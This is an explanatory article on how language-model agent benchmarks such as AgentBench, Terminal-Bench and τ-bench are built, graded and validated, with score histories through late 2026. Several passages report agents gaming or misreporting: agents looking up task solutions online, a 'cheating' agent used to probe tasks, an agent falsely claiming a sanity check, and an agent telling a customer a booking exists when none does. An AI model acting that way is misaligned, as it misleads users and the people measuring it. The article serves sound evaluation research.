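# Design and validity of benchmarks for language-model agents

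## What an agent benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems and track their progress. In early benchmarks for language models, the model gave one reply to each question, and a program compared the reply with an answer key. An agent benchmark gives the model a task and an environment in which it can act, such as a Linux command line or an airline's customer service desk. When the model stops, the benchmark's software checks whether the task is done. The score is the share of attempts that pass.

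### Fixed answers and changing environments

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, is a clear example of the exam format. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break it down into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering a short word problem) and a metric (an exact match with the correct answer). Each question contains the facts needed to solve it, and the problem does not change even if the model writes many lines of working before it answers.

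Counting the files in a directory on an unfamiliar computer is simple, but a model cannot do it by reasoning alone. It has to run a command, read the result and use it to choose the next command. Other tasks produce no answer to compare with a key. If the model is told to make every file in a folder read-only, a grader has to check the files themselves. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation*, an introductory blog post published through the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes this as the difference between output and outcome, and compares it to the difference between testing an engine and testing a car.

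Working in steps also lets mistakes compound, because each command acts on whatever the earlier commands left behind. A file deleted by mistake at the second step is still missing at the tenth. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives this as one reason why agents are hard to evaluate. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes feedback part of the definition of a terminal agent, so a system that writes a patch in one go, without running anything and reacting to the result, does not count as one.

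### One small task from start to finish

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes a set of operating-system problems. Each model gets the same short worked example before it gets a problem to solve.

A *task* is one problem in a benchmark. It consists of an instruction, a starting state and a way to decide success. In one example, the instruction is to report how many files are in `/etc`, the directory where Linux keeps its configuration. The starting state is a fresh Ubuntu system in a Docker container, an isolated system that software can start from a stored image and delete afterwards. This container is the *environment*, which the agent acts on. It runs a shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

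Under the prompt's rules, the model writes a line of reasoning each turn and then takes exactly one of three actions: run shell code, declare the job finished, or give an answer. In the example, the model first runs `ls /etc` to list the directory. The output starts with names such as `cron.hourly` and `fuse.conf`, then breaks off with a notice that it was too long. Counting the names shown would give a wrong number, so the model next runs `ls -1 /etc | wc -l`, which prints one name per line and counts the lines. The result is 220. The model submits this as its answer, a checking script runs, and the loop ends.

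One such attempt is a *trial*, and the full record of its messages, actions and observations is the *trajectory*. The program that decides whether the trial succeeded is the *grader*. In AgentBench it is a chain of scripts, each of which receives the model's answer and the outputs of the scripts before it; the trial succeeds only if every script exits without an error code. (The number 220 is open to dispute, as it happens. The command counts subdirectories such as `cron.hourly` along with ordinary files, and it skips hidden files. A grader that counted ordinary files only would reject it.)

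This example also needs two other pieces of software, a scaffold and an evaluation harness. A language model only turns text into more text, so the *scaffold* builds the prompt, finds the command in the model's reply, passes it to the shell and adds the result to the history before calling the model again. The model and scaffold together form the *executor*, the agent under test, and a score always reflects both. The *evaluation harness* starts a clean environment for each task, runs the executor in it, enforces limits (eight rounds by default in AgentBench's operating-system set) and collects the grades. The boundary between scaffold and harness can be unclear. AgentBench supplies both the prompt format and the loop, so much of what would elsewhere be scaffold comes with the benchmark.

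Terminology varies across the field, and "harness" is the most confusing term. Anthropic distinguishes an evaluation harness from an agent harness, which it also calls a scaffold. Bin and colleagues use "harness" alone to mean the scaffold, the layer that connects the model to the system on which its commands run. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, was still asking in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* which terms the field should standardize.

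### Adding a customer

In the file-counting task, the instruction contains the whole request from the start. Customer-service work seldom begins with a complete request, so a second main kind of benchmark adds a simulated person, played by a language model, to the environment. The best-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customers of a shop and an airline.

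In one airline task, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to change the flight. The *domain policy*, the written company rules that the agent must follow, forbids the change, so the agent has to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. The customer is played by a *user simulator*, a language model with a hidden instruction that describes who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. The agent never sees this instruction and has to learn the facts through conversation. It also uses tools, small programs that look up or change records in the airline's database. The simulator sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and neither can view the database directly.

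The conversation ends when the simulator produces a stop signal. The grader then compares the final database with the one that correct handling of the case would have produced, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. Checking the database matters because an agent can tell a customer that a flight is booked when no reservation exists, as in Anthropic's example.

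A simulated customer costs less than a human tester and can make the same request any number of times, with wording that varies from one trial to the next. Yao and colleagues use this variation to test reliability, because a single trial would not reveal that an agent handles a request in one phrasing but fails in another.

### The formal picture

Both kinds of benchmark fit the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model from decision theory in which an agent acts step by step on a system whose full state it cannot see. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) write it as a tuple (U, S, A, O, T, R) in *InterCode*, an early benchmark for interactive coding. The table shows what each symbol stands for in the two examples above.

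| Symbol | Meaning | Counting files | Changing a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | instructions | the request to count the files in `/etc` | the customer's hidden instruction and the company rules |
| S | states | everything in the container | the database and the conversation so far |
| A | actions | a shell command, or submitting an answer | a tool call, or a message to the customer |
| O | observations | printed output, perhaps cut short | a tool's result, or the customer's reply |
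| T | transitions | the shell carries out the command | the database code runs, or the simulator replies |
| R | reward | 1 if all checking scripts pass, otherwise 0 | 1 if the final database and the information given are right, otherwise 0 |

A trial starts with an instruction u and a state s₀. The executor may not see all of u, so let x stand for what it can read at the outset: the whole request in the file-counting task, but only the company rules and the customer's opening message in the airline case. At step t the executor chooses an action from x and from what has happened since:

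a_t ~ π(· | x, a₀, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Here π stands for the executor's behaviour, and the sign ~ marks a random draw, since language models usually sample their output. The environment moves from s_t to s_{t+1} and returns the observation o_{t+1}. This repeats until the executor submits at some step T, and the grader computes r = R(s_T, submit). Yang and colleagues let r take any value from 0 to 1 but count a trial as a success only when r = 1; AgentBench's operating-system set and τ-bench allow only 0 and 1. If a benchmark has N tasks, runs n trials of each, and c_i trials of task i succeed, the *success rate* is

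(1/N) · Σ c_i / n.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the model may not see the whole state, as with the cut-off listing, where all the names were in the state but only some reached the model. The second command changed no file in `/etc` and was useful only for the observation it returned. Much of what agents do in these benchmarks is gather information like this.

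When a benchmark includes a simulated customer, some transitions are deterministic and others are random. Yao and colleagues implement the database as ordinary Python functions, so the same call on the same records always has the same effect. The customer's replies, however, are sampled from a language model, so an executor that behaved identically in two trials could face two different conversations. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer tools as well, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone. The process then has two players, each with its own actions and observations, who take turns and share one reward. The agent may know what is wrong with the phone and still fail, because it has to talk the customer through the repair.

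Running the benchmark only requires counting how often r equals 1, not solving the decision process mathematically. The count can mislead in several ways, because people wrote the program R and chose the tasks.

### Three kinds of validity

An agent with the right ability should complete the task, and completing it properly should earn a passing grade. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) name one condition for each of these relationships in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

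*Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. τ-bench's airline set lacked task validity, since an agent that returned only empty responses succeeded on 38% of the tasks. Some customers in the set request things that the rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing.

A benchmark has *outcome validity* when a trial passes if and only if the agent completed the task. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, lacks it because a wrong repair can pass when the tests miss some cases where the program still breaks.

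Those two examples inflate scores, but a benchmark can also violate the "if and only if" condition by failing a capable agent. For example, if the grader for the file-counting instruction accepted only the number of ordinary files, a capable agent would fail just because it interpreted "files" loosely.

A benchmark has *construct validity* if its score measures the ability that people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where it was applied to traits, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is not evidence of skill with large numbers. In their review of 445 language-model benchmarks, 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. A benchmark can have sound tasks and sound graders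 and still lack it. For example, a hundred flawless file-counting problems would measure file counting very well but give an employer almost no evidence of whether an agent can run a server.

### From single commands to whole jobs

Research on command-line tasks began with translation. *NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) collected 9,305 pairs of an English sentence and a one-line command for Bash, the most common Linux shell. A system read the sentence and wrote the command, but nobody ran it. Three freelancers judged by majority vote whether the command was correct, because many different commands do the same job and no program can decide in general whether two of them are equivalent. *NL2Bash* left the alternative, running both commands and comparing their effects, to future work. The best system's first suggestion was fully correct 36% of the time.

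Yang and colleagues took up that alternative in 2023. They kept 200 of the NL2Bash commands, rewrote vague requests to name particular files, and put the problems into Docker containers where a model could try a command, see the result and try again. The grader compared the changes to the file system and the last output with those of a known correct command. AgentBench, released the same year, had 144 operating-system test problems and seven other environments, including databases, a card game and web shopping. Liu and colleagues ran 27 models through it. τ-bench added the simulated customer and the company rules in June 2024.

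Terminal-Bench, released on 19 May 2025, has much larger tasks. The 80 problems in its first release included building the Linux kernel from source and fitting peaks in a spectrum with unusual units. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and by February 2026 *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) had described it as the standard benchmark for agents in the terminal. Within months, *TerminalWorld* (2026) questioned the construct validity of such benchmarks on the grounds that their tasks often differ from what developers do at the command line, so a high score may be a poor guide to routine work.

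## How command-line tasks are built and run

Benchmark designers can keep tasks close to what developers do at the command line by starting from questions developers have asked. Liu and colleagues built about half of AgentBench's operating-system set this way. They collected 6,000 problems tagged "bash" or "shell", along with their solutions, from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and sorted them by votes. Eight annotators who had studied programming picked challenging problems and turned each into one or more tasks. Each problem took about two hours because the annotator had to write the instruction, the scripts that set up the situation, and the scripts that judge the result. The team then cross-checked every task.

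GPT-4 wrote the other half of the tasks, mostly questions with short answers. The team kept a generated task only if its set-up script ran without error and its example solution passed its own checks. This filter removes broken tasks, but it lets through any task whose solution and checks are based on the same misreading of the instruction. GPT-4 also got the highest score on the set. The paper's results table gives one figure for human-written and generated tasks together, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 did better on the tasks it wrote.

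### What an AgentBench task contains

Each task has an instruction and a Docker image, and may have two scripts that prepare the container. The initialization script runs first, on its own, and creates whatever the instruction assumes exists, such as user accounts or files. The harness then opens the agent's shell and runs the start script inside it to apply settings that last only for that session, such as the current folder. A list of scripts called the "checking pipeline" grades the task. Some tasks also include an example script, a reference solution that the team used only for filtering.

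Liu and colleagues distinguish two types of task. In a question-answering task, the agent must find a fact about the system, such as how many users have a home directory outside `/home`, and submit it as an answer. In an operation task, the agent must change the system and then only has to announce that it has finished. The same pipeline can grade both types because a checking script can read the submitted answer, inspect the container, or both.

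The harness first creates the container and runs the preparatory scripts. The agent then has eight rounds to declare the job finished or give an answer, and it fails if it does neither. The prompt forbids commands that wait for typed input, which rules out interactive text editors. If the conversation grows beyond roughly 3,500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the harness replaces the oldest exchanges with a notice. Each model attempted each task once and was set to always choose its most likely next token.

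In the last stage the checking scripts f₁, …, f_n run in order. If o₀ is the agent's answer and o_k the output of script k, then

o_k = f_k(o₀, o₁, …, o_{k−1}).

This chaining lets one script collect facts and later ones check them. Each script must exit with code 0, the Unix convention for "no error".

### A worked example

One operation task in the paper is to "recursively set all directory files to read-only, excluding mine". The details and scripts that follow are invented to show how the pipeline could handle this task.

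The instruction alone doesn't make a task. "Mine" means nothing until the container has users, and on Linux only a file's owner or the administrator account, root, can change its permissions. The agent therefore has to work as root, and the instruction has to say whose files to spare. A fuller version might be: in `/srv/team`, make every file read-only except those that belong to the user mia. The initialization script creates accounts for mia and tom, and three files:

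- `/srv/team/plan.txt`, which belongs to tom
- `/srv/team/notes/log.txt`, which belongs to tom
- `/srv/team/notes/draft.txt`, which belongs to mia

All three start with the permission code 644. Its digits give the rights of the owner, the owner's group and everyone else, with 4 for reading and 2 for writing, so the owner can read and write and all others can only read. A file that nobody may write to has the code 444. Three checking scripts could then be:

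```
# f1: list all files with owner and permissions; fail unless there are three
list=$(find /srv/team -type f -printf '%u %m %p\n' | sort)
echo "$list"
[ "$(echo "$list" | wc -l)" -eq 3 ]

# f2: fail if anyone can still write to a file that is not mia's
echo "$o1" | awk '$1 != "mia" && $2 ~ /[2367]/ {bad=1} END {exit bad+0}'

# f3: fail if the permissions of mia's file have changed
echo "$o1" | awk '$1 == "mia" && $2 != "644" {bad=1} END {exit bad+0}'
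```

Here `$o1` stands for the listing that f₁ printed. The agent's answer o₀ is empty, as in any operation task, and none of the scripts uses it. The table shows the exit codes after four different commands.

| Command the agent ran before finishing | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find /srv/team -type f ! -user mia -exec chmod a-w {} +` | 0 | 0 | 0 | success |
| `chmod -R a-w /srv/team` | 0 | 0 | 1 | failure: mia's file is read-only too |
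| `chmod a-w /srv/team/*` | 0 | 1 | 0 | failure: the command missed `log.txt` in the subfolder |
| `find /srv/team -type f ! -user mia -delete` | 1 | 0 | 0 | failure: tom's files are gone |

The last row shows why the files need to be counted. If tom's files are gone, none of them is writable, so f₂ passes. The three scripts still don't check the files' contents, so an agent that emptied `plan.txt` and then made it read-only would pass. The person writing the checks has to anticipate such cases, so two hours per problem seems reasonable.

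### The 2023 result

GPT-4 solved 61 of the 144 test tasks (42.4%). GPT-3.5 came second with 32.6%, the best openly available models reached 15.3%, and the average over all 27 models was 10.8%. A development set of 26 tasks is public.

The limit of eight rounds accounts for only part of the failures. On average, 23.9% of trials ran out of rounds or got stuck in repetition, while 75.0% ended normally, with the agent keeping to the format and stopping in time. Since the average success rate was 10.8%, roughly 64% of all trials must have ended normally but with the wrong result.

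The AgentBench set is no longer used to measure leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, links to dozens of other evaluations. Five of the company's evaluations are versions or offshoots of Terminal-Bench, and none is AgentBench. Agents have eight hours for each task in the current Terminal-Bench.

### Terminal-Bench's task folder

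Terminal-Bench stores each task as a folder of files, whose parts correspond closely to those of an AgentBench task.

| Part | AgentBench's operating-system set (2023) | Terminal-Bench at launch (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | a problem description | `task.yaml` |
| Environment | a Docker image, with optional preparatory scripts | a `Dockerfile`, or `docker-compose.yaml` |
| Grader | a list of checking scripts | `run-tests.sh` and `test_outputs.py` |
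| Reference solution | an optional example script | `solution.sh` or `solution.yaml` |

Terminal-Bench now requires a reference solution for every task, and a person has verified each one. This rules out tasks that were impossible when the solution was checked. Each task also has a time limit and its own container image, with the necessary packages and files already in place. The tests check only the final state of the container, not the commands that led to it, so an agent can build a program with any tools as long as the result works.

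Terminal-Bench also includes a simple agent, Terminus, for comparing models that other companies' agents don't support. Terminus gives the model a single terminal window and lets it send keystrokes. The model can therefore open an editor, answer a prompt or interrupt a program that hangs, whereas models in AgentBench could only submit complete commands.

Anyone can run Terminal-Bench by following its current instructions, which use Harbor, the evaluation harness that replaced the original in November 2025. A single command specifies the task-set version, the scaffold, the model and the number of trials per task (five in the official example). Some tasks now need a graphics processor, so an ordinary laptop can no longer run the full set.

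### How agents failed at launch

The launch announcement describes three trajectories. In the easiest, the agent has to encrypt a file with an unfamiliar command-line tool. It runs the tool with `--help`, reads the description of the options and succeeds. This tests whether an agent can learn to use a tool during the task, since no model could have learned this one from its training data.

In the second trajectory, Terminus with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has to build a Linux kernel from source. The agent installs a text editor, nano, which the task doesn't require, and then can't operate its interactive screen. It could have started again and written the file with an ordinary command, but it gives up. The keystroke interface made this failure possible, whereas AgentBench's prompt would have forbidden nano.

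In the third, a scientific task, the agent must fit curves to two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of how a material scatters light. The file gives wavelengths in nanometres instead of the usual wavenumbers, but the agent looks for the peaks at their wavenumber positions. The fitting program runs without errors but returns meaningless results, including negative heights and extremely wide peaks. The agent then says it is doing a sanity check, but it misses all of these problems.

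The developers selected these cases, so the cases can't show how common each kind of failure was. The Raman case is like most of the AgentBench failures in that the job ended normally with a wrong result. Overall, the developers concluded that agents struggled to chain actions together, reason over long contexts, act independently within their limits and carry out sensitive operations safely.

By version 4.0 (August 2026), Terminal-Bench reports few trials that end before the agent has finished. Most of these end because the model refuses the task or exceeds the maximum output length. A refusal lowers the success rate as much as a wrong result does, although it may not show whether the model could have done the task.

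### Finding and checking the tasks

Volunteers and companies propose Terminal-Bench tasks from their own experience, rather than drawing them from a collection like the 6,000 Stack Overflow posts, and the organisers decide which to accept. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, for example, contributed the kernel task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 100 publicly visible tasks for the first version, 80 of which the benchmark used. The task files contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers search a model's training data for leaked copies.

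The first round of checking was too light. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) describes a task that required the agent to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Verifying a reference solution does not prevent this, because the verification goes out of date.

The 89 tasks in version 2.0 are a new selection rather than the previous 80 plus nine more. Snorkel AI, one of the companies that contributed tasks, reports on its page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* that the organisers removed tasks that were easy, that nobody could reproduce or that had arbitrary pass thresholds. People and language models then checked each remaining task for clear instructions, reproducibility and solvability. Contributors labelled 4 of the 89 tasks as easy, 55 as medium and 30 as hard.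 Software engineering has 26 tasks and system administration has 9. The rest cover other areas, including security and data science, and one is a game.

The organisers wanted the best agents of the time to score below 50%, while a sufficiently capable agent could score close to 100%. These aims conflict when a task is faulty, because the scores alone don't distinguish an impossible task from a hard one. Even after the extra checking, Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, which version 2.1 then repaired.

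### The design of versions 3.0 and 4.0

Terminal-Bench 3.0, from July 2026, has a new set of 74 harder tasks in seven domains. Some involve networks of several containers or need graphics processors. The tasks extend well beyond ordinary programming, and the files agents submit include database snapshots, trained machine-learning models, chip designs, formal proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores. The range of domains partly addresses the complaint that terminal benchmarks are unlike real work, though a wide range of tasks can still be unrepresentative of everyday work.

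Before a task enters the set, the organisers run three kinds of agent on it. An "oracle" agent carries out the reference solution, which should pass. A leading model attempts the task, and its trajectory can reveal an ambiguous instruction or an unreasonable test. A "cheating" agent looks for ways to pass without doing the work. Experts in the field also judge whether the task is realistic and whether the tests require exactly what the instruction specifies. More than 100 people contributed or reviewed tasks.

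Agents have open access to the internet. The developers' reason is that agents show their abilities best when they have all their usual tools, and a human engineer would certainly look things up. The drawback is that an agent may look up the solution. On version 2.0, also open to the internet, some agents did, according to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*. For 3.0 the developers added an instruction not to search for solutions or hints to the specific task, and they describe it as surprisingly effective. This is weaker protection than cutting the connection, since it depends on the model's obedience, and the developers later removed two tasks because solutions had become public. (They also moved the tests into a separate container, which the agent never enters.)

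Version 3.0 also gives the agent its time limit, which a person doing the same job would normally know. An agent that doesn't know the limit can't sensibly choose between a slow, thorough method and a quick one, and it may lose hours of good work by starting a long computation just before the deadline.

Even a known deadline can be too short. For version 4.0, the developers ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they expected agents to need, then looked for a setting that did not affect the scores. They chose a limit of eight hours for every task, which leading models rarely or never reach. One exception was Anthropic's Sonnet 5, which sometimes ran out of time and used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for the company's Opus 5. Version 4.0 keeps 66 of the 74 tasks, some with corrections.

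The new limits may have changed the order of the models. On 3.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were nearly tied at 34.4% and 33.8%. On 4.0, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.3% and Fable 5 at 44.5%, each with the same scaffold as before. Fable 5 might have been the model that was short of time on 3.0. But the tasks also changed, and these totals don't show how much each change contributed.

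### Scores from 2025 to December 2026

The leading scores below come from different agents on different sets of tasks, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 43.2% in May 2025; 52% in June 2025 |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | 84.7% in the archived standings |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 83.4% in May 2026; 87.6% in October 2026 |
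| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 34.4% at release; 42.7% later |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 64.8% or 67.2%, depending on who ran the test |
| 4.1 | late 2026 | 66 | 71.2% in early December 2026 |

The first figure, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, was the lowest benchmark score that the company published for the model, according to Merrill and Shaw (2025). A month later, Terminal-Bench (2025) reported a score of 52% for an agent from the company Warp.

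Terminal-Bench 2.0's organisers had aimed for scores under 50%, but the best of 142 submissions, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a scaffold called NexAU-AHE, reached 84.7%. The median submission scored 44%. On the repaired version 2.1, the official leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4%, dated 1 May 2026. The testing company Vals AI reports separate results in *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), where Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had reached 87.6% by 1 October, averaging a little over six minutes and 50 cents per task.

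Models are hard to tell apart when their scores cluster near the top. On version 2.1, Fable 5 scored 83.8% and the older Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%, a gap of 4.9 points. On version 3.0, they scored 33.8% and 21.1%, a gap of 12.7 points. Since the models were the same, the drop of at least 50 points in each score came entirely from the harder tasks.

Within months, agents had closed much of that gap too. On version 4.0, Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 first with 64.8% (±3.1 points), followed by Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol tied at 58.2%, but the full run cost about $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol. Sonnet 5 had the most expensive run on the list, at $9,600, and came second from last with 12.4%.

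When Artificial Analysis ran version 4.0 independently, a different model came first. As of early December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro leads its ranking with 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Snorkel AI reports 60.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same version, and this six-point difference is larger than the gap between first and third place in either ranking. Differences in scaffold or settings could explain it, and chance could explain part of it, since each score has a margin of error of about three points.

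Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks with updated graders. In Snorkel AI's latest standings, a system called Copilot Fusion leads with 71.2%, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are tied at 65.8%. Scores have risen even faster on Terminal-Bench-Science, an offshoot for research work whose 70 tasks come from scientists' own projects. When it opened in 2026, the best score was 30.0%, from Opus 5. By early December, GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1%.

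## How simulated customer-service tasks are built

τ-bench splits the facts of each task between the agent and a simulated customer, who must talk to combine them. In Terminal-Bench, the agent can read its whole instruction before it runs a command. The table shows how the facts are split for the shop, with database and tool counts from the edition that Barres and colleagues published with τ²-bench.

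| Part | Contents in the retail domain | Can the agent see it? | Can the user simulator see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders | only through tools | no |
| Tools | 7 that change records, 6 that only read them | yes | no |
| Domain policy | rules for cancellations, returns and exchanges | yes | no |
| User instruction | who the customer is and what they want | no | yes |
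| Reference answer | the correct changes, and any facts the agent must state | no | no |

Only the grader uses the reference answer. The airline domain has the same five parts, with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations in place of the products and orders.

### Three stages of construction

Yao and colleagues first designed the database structure, the tools and the domain policy by hand, as simplified versions of what a real company would have. Some rules are built into the tools' code. The return tool, for example, gives an error if the order hasn't been delivered. Other rules, such as the requirement to get the customer's explicit agreement before changing a record, exist only in the written policy, so an agent can break them without seeing an error.

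In the second stage, a language model helped to fill the database with customers, orders and flights. In the third, people wrote the user instructions and reference answers. This took care because the grader compares the final database with a single correct one. The conversation can go in many directions, but every acceptable version has to end in the same records. An instruction to exchange a lamp "for a different one" would not work, because any other lamp in stock would satisfy the customer but only one would match the reference. The instructions therefore specify preferences and fallback choices, and sometimes the order in which the customer should raise things.

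Gaps of this kind are easy to miss when reading an instruction, so the team ran an agent based on GPT-4-turbo, a leading model of the time, on each draft, read the trajectory and reworded the instruction. Repeated runs were useful because the simulator improvises whatever its instruction leaves open. The customer's choice then varies between trials, and a competent agent fails whenever that choice differs from the reference. The team inspected tasks with low success rates and used the trajectories to determine whether the agent or the instruction was at fault.

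Many faults still got through. According to *Benchmark*, a page from Princeton HAL, a university project that compares agents, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems. Princeton HAL's description of the 26 remaining tasks lists some of these problems, including reference answers that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling and tasks with dates in the past.

### Mei Davis's water bottle

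In one of the paper's retail tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her instructions are to mention both requests together. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

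The customer can have the return or the exchange but not both, because the shop accepts either request only for an order marked "delivered", and either one changes that status. Returning the bottle would give her $54.04 back, and the exchange would save her $41.64. The reference answer therefore contains one change to the database, the return of the bottle, and two pieces of text that the agent must tell her: 54.04 and 41.64.

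Most of the instruction ensures that only one outcome is correct. "Cheapest" determines which bed and chair she would get, and her wish to save money determines whether she chooses the return or the exchange. The simulator is told to mention both wishes together because it might otherwise ask for the exchange first, and an agent that correctly carried it out right away would rule out the return.

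The reward is a product of two checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one produced by making the reference changes to a fresh copy, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain every required piece of text, and 0 otherwise. The agent passes only if both factors are 1.

In a conversation that passes (the details here are invented), the agent asks Mei to identify herself, finds her account by name and postcode, and opens the order. It looks up the other versions of the bed and chair, calculates the price differences, and explains that she must choose between a refund of $54.04 and a saving of $41.64. Mei picks the return. The agent repeats the details, she agrees, and it calls the return tool.

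In one failed conversation, the agent opens the same order and offers to refund $54.04 for the bottle. Mei agrees, and the agent processes the return before turning to the bed and chair. It then tells her that an exchange is no longer possible. The database is exactly right, but the agent never told Mei how much the exchange would have saved her, so the reward is 0. The table also includes two other failures.

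| What the agent did | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave both amounts, then returned the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| returned the bottle without working out the exchange | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gave both amounts, then exchanged the bed and chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gave both amounts and announced the return, but never called the tool | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This reward does not depend on how the agent reached the final state. An agent that returned the bottle without first asking for Mei's agreement would break the policy and still score 1, as long as it told her both amounts. Some newer benchmarks check more of the process. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) describes 555 tasks that use customer records. Each task has its own checks, which can cover the agent's actions, their order, its response, and records it must not change. A trial succeeds only if it passes every check for its task, and the sixteen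 systems tested had success rates between 64% and 84%.

### The results of 2024

The best agent in the original paper, which used GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of trials across the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% across the 50 airline tasks. It was also inconsistent from one trial to the next, which Yao and colleagues measured with pass^k, the chance that all k trials of a task succeed.

They then sorted 36 of GPT-4o's retail failures by cause. In just over half, the agent passed a wrong value to a tool or gave the customer wrong information, for example by miscalculating a price difference. In a quarter, it made a decision that the rules didn't allow or require. In the remaining fifth or so, it completed only some parts of a request. The agent mostly understood roughly what the customer wanted but got a detail of the records or rules wrong.

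*SABER* (2025) examined the same question with a regression on trajectories from three models, separating actions that change records from those that only gather information. Each additional deviation in the number of record-changing actions lowered the odds of success by 55% to 92% in airline tasks and by 87% to 96% in retail tasks. Part of this effect follows from how the reward is defined, since an extra or missing change usually leaves the database different from the reference, whereas an unnecessary lookup is not penalized.

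### A customer with a phone

Mei can only talk to the agent, but customers in the telecom domain that Barres and colleagues added in June 2025 also have a simulated phone, with 15 tools that read its state and 15 that change it. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, which cover only four customers, nine lines and five plans. Some repairs can be made only on the phone, and others, such as enabling roaming for a line, only in the company's system.

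The designers also built the domain differently. They prompted a language model to write a requirements document, and then the database, the tools and a set of unit tests, which they corrected by hand until the code passed. A model wrote the policy from the finished tasks and their solutions, mostly as step-by-step instructions for finding a fault. The airline and retail policies came before their tasks, and annotators had to find situations that would test them.

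No one wrote the telecom tasks one at a time. They consist of *atomic subtasks*, each of which is a single problem with three kinds of function:

- **Initialization functions** cause the problem. One of them switches airplane mode on.
- **Solution functions** are the tool calls that fix it. Here the customer toggles airplane mode.
- **Assertion functions** test whether the final state is acceptable, for instance whether the phone has service.

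The designers put subtasks that exclude one another, or are alternatives, into the same group. To make a full task, the generator takes at most one subtask from each group and joins their functions together. If group i contains n_i subtasks, this gives

(1 + n₁) × (1 + n₂) × … × (1 + n_m) − 1

possible tasks from m groups, where the 1 in each bracket stands for leaving that group out and the final subtraction removes the task with no problem in it. Three groups with one, two and one subtasks would already give 11 tasks. The telecom domain has 15 groups spread over three kinds of complaint (no service, no mobile data, and trouble with picture messages), and they yield 2,285 tasks.

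Suppose a customer abroad complains that mobile data doesn't work. The generator might have switched airplane mode on, turned mobile data off on the phone, and disabled roaming for the line. The customer can fix the first two problems, but only the agent can fix the third. The customer knows only the symptom, so the agent has to find all three causes through questions and lookups.

### How the generator proves that a task is solvable

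Let s be the state after all initialization functions have run, f₁, …, f_n the solution functions, and A(s) a test that is 1 if every assertion holds and 0 if any fails. The generator keeps a task if

A(f_n(…f₁(s)…)) = 1

and if A is still 0 after each shorter sequence f₁, …, f_k with k < n. The first condition shows that the task can be solved with the available tools. The second rules out tasks that solve themselves or that an agent can finish by carrying out only the beginning of the solution. *Tau3 Bench*, an unofficial guide to the open code, adds that this check runs in a fresh copy of the environment and that no language model invents the tasks.

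In Terminal-Bench, a person must verify a reference solution for every task. Here a program does the equivalent for 2,285 tasks and can repeat the check whenever someone changes the tools. But the program applies the fixes directly, so it doesn't test whether a simulated customer will follow the agent's directions.

Telecom's grading also does not require one exact final database. Only the assertions count, so an agent may fix the phone by any route that restores the connection. However, an agent could also make an unnecessary change to the customer's account and still pass if no assertion covers it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) introduces a Microsoft benchmark of 507 business workflows whose checks accept different valid routes but reject runs with extra or missing effects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of trials in that benchmark.

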